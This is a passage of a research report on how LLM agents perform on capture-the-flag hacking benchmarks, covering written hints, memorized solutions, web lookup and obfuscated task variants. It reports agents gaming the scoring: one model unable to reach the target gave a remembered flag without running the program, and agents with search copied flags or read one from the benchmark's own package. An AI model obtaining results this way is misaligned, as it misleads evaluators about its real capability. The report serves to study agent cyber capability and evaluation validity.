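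Security knowledge may matter most in the routine parts of an intrusion. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives agents partial credit for milestones taken from published solutions. Many agents made progress on the early steps of finding and listing what is on the target, but failed at later stages that required longer planning, creative exploitation or adaptation to unexpected output.

### Agents that receive the route in writing

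A tester can measure the effect of knowledge more directly by giving it to the agent. Shanghai AI Lab did this on the nine PACEBench scenarios that involve a single known vulnerability, providing either a general description of the vulnerability or a detailed write-up of the solution. Each vulnerability also had a human benchmark from a public practice platform, where success rates ranged from 28% to 86%.

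The write-up generally improved success, most clearly on database attacks and on flaws that let an attacker read files. In two other scenarios, one involving command injection and the other path traversal, nearly every model failed with either prompt and could not follow the route to the goal even when it was written out.

In some cases, a model succeeded with the short description after failing with the write-up. The laboratory suggests that human solutions can constrain a model's exploration, but chance may be enough to explain these cases. The laboratory counted a scenario as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts with either prompt will solve the scenario with the short description and fail with the write-up about 22% of the time.

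An agent that fails even when given the route may lack the skill to carry out a step, misread the results, or need a tool that the test environment does not provide. The hints that AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the leading questions in Cybench's guided runs did little to help agents finish.

But such failures do not rule out poor recovery. A write-up normally records the route that worked and omits the author's errors. If a command returns something the write-up does not mention, the agent has to diagnose the problem itself. A write-up therefore mainly raises p, and it raises r only when the agent failed because it was on the wrong route. An agent that can't repair a malformed command will fail with or without the write-up.

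Hints can have a much larger effect when the steps are easy. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent in a simulator had to get lamps made by finding parts and people to wire them. A hint told it where to buy the parts, who could do the wiring, and that phone stands worked well but were scarce. With the hint, the average rose from 1.0 lamp per trial to 9.2. Without it, the agent turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget. One fact was enough to correct that mistake, but it would not be enough for an agent that cannot write a working exploit.

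*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) concludes instead that security agents have more trouble recognising a vulnerability than exploiting it. The best configurations solved 19 of 30 web tasks, and all of them failed on the same categories of vulnerability, whatever the model or scaffold. The paper infers that recognition is the harder step because a planning module helped more than any other component. This inference is indirect, since a planner can also help by keeping an agent organised, and some of the failures came from an environment that could not display web pages as a browser does. If the inference is right, telling an agent which vulnerability is present should help a great deal on these tasks.

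Each account may be right for different tasks. A hint test on a cyber range could show which applies to a particular obstacle, such as the one that stopped the first Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint in the IT section of Cooling Tower.

### Remembered solutions

Training data may include solutions to public tasks. An agent that remembers a solution makes few errors, so its p is high on old tasks for a reason that doesn't apply to new ones. Memory can also look like recovery. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly failed to download the program it was meant to examine because it could not reach the host. It searched the local files and found nothing useful, then called the task "well-known" and gave the correct flag. A scorer who checks only the flag would count this as a recovery, although the agent never ran the program.

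*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared old tasks with new ones by entering agents in five live competitions in 2025, before any solutions existed. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 14.4% of 180 older tasks, from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, but only 6.3% of the live ones. Memorized solutions may explain part of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder.

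To isolate the effect of remembered solutions, Lee and colleagues reran the older tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and told the agents not to use pre-trained knowledge of the assignment. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. If the instruction had no effect, a difference this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The instruction may also have discouraged legitimate use of general security knowledge, so the drop does not precisely measure how much remembered solutions helped.

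Looking up solutions is a separate problem and had a larger effect. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on the older tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it used a published write-up. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

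Newer models seem to rarely recall flags from memory. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* audited 1,056 flags that six 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, recovered on four public benchmarks. For 72.9% of the flags, the transcript showed an attack that the agent had carried out. Of the flags without adequate support, 151 had been exposed where the agent could read them, and only 17 involved recall or outside lookup.

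However, this audit would miss cases where a model remembers how to solve a task and then performs the attack, because the transcript would show a genuine exploit. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of how often agents recite answers, but not of how much they rely on having seen the task before.

Tasks without public solutions prevent agents from succeeding by recalling one. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses vulnerabilities for which researchers attest that no specific solution was public. Zero Energy had no planted route that anyone could have written up. Agents can still draw on general knowledge of similar systems, so success on these tasks doesn't show that they reasoned without prior knowledge.

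### Tasks rewritten without changing their logic

Another way to test for memory is to change how a task looks without changing its solution. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capture the Flags* with 16 Python tasks, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode. They chose tasks that strong models of 2025 could already solve reliably, so that a failure would suggest the changes had caused it. Their software produced 23 altered versions of each task, making a family of 24 with the original.

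Some versions had new names for everything in the code. Others had extra loops, conditions, functions or misleading comments that did not affect what the program did, or all four at once. The most severe change used an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles names, encrypts text and compresses the program. The researchers ran 13 configurations of nine models on every version, five times each, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

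| Change to the code | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator | 28.4% |

Changing the names in the code made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on familiar wording. They do not seem to have been reciting memorized flags either. An agent that knew the flag could have submitted it without reading the program, yet most attempts on obfuscated versions failed. Three of the 16 tasks required little more than running the supplied program and stayed easy in every version. Without them, the success rate on obfuscated code would be about 12%.

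Every version in a family has the same underlying solution, so the experiment cannot rule out that a model learned the solution to the original and applied it once it recognised the problem. High scores on the rewritten versions therefore show that a model can find a known weakness in unfamiliar code, but they are weaker evidence that it could devise a new attack when the known one fails.

Across all models and runs, the agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original tasks and 8,776 on the versions with all four additions. They adapted by searching the program for security-related terms and reading the surrounding lines instead of the whole program. This resembles recovery, but an agent can also adapt this way before anything has failed.

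More reasoning had no consistent effect. Honarvar and colleagues ran four models at their default and high-reasoning settings. The scores below estimate how often a configuration would do better than another chosen at random on the same version of a task, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Default setting | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 52.4% |
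| Kimi K2 | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% | 47.6% |

GPT-5.1 improved and Gemini 3 Pro got worse, both by more than the margins of error. The token limit may have hidden some of the benefit, since reasoning leaves fewer tokens for commands. In the Shanghai comparisons of thinking on and off, by contrast, the limit on messages favoured thinking.

According to Honarvar and colleagues, 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. The agents rarely settled on a false answer, unlike many of those in the Shanghai test. A larger token budget might have saved some runs, but the researchers did not test one.

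Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated Cybench task show how a single mistake can use up a model's token budget. The model had the same knowledge of security both times, and in each attempt it quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one attempt the script worked, and the model solved the task fairly easily. In the other, the script contained a syntax error, and the model tried several ineffective approaches before it wrote a correct version. By then it had too few tokens left to finish.
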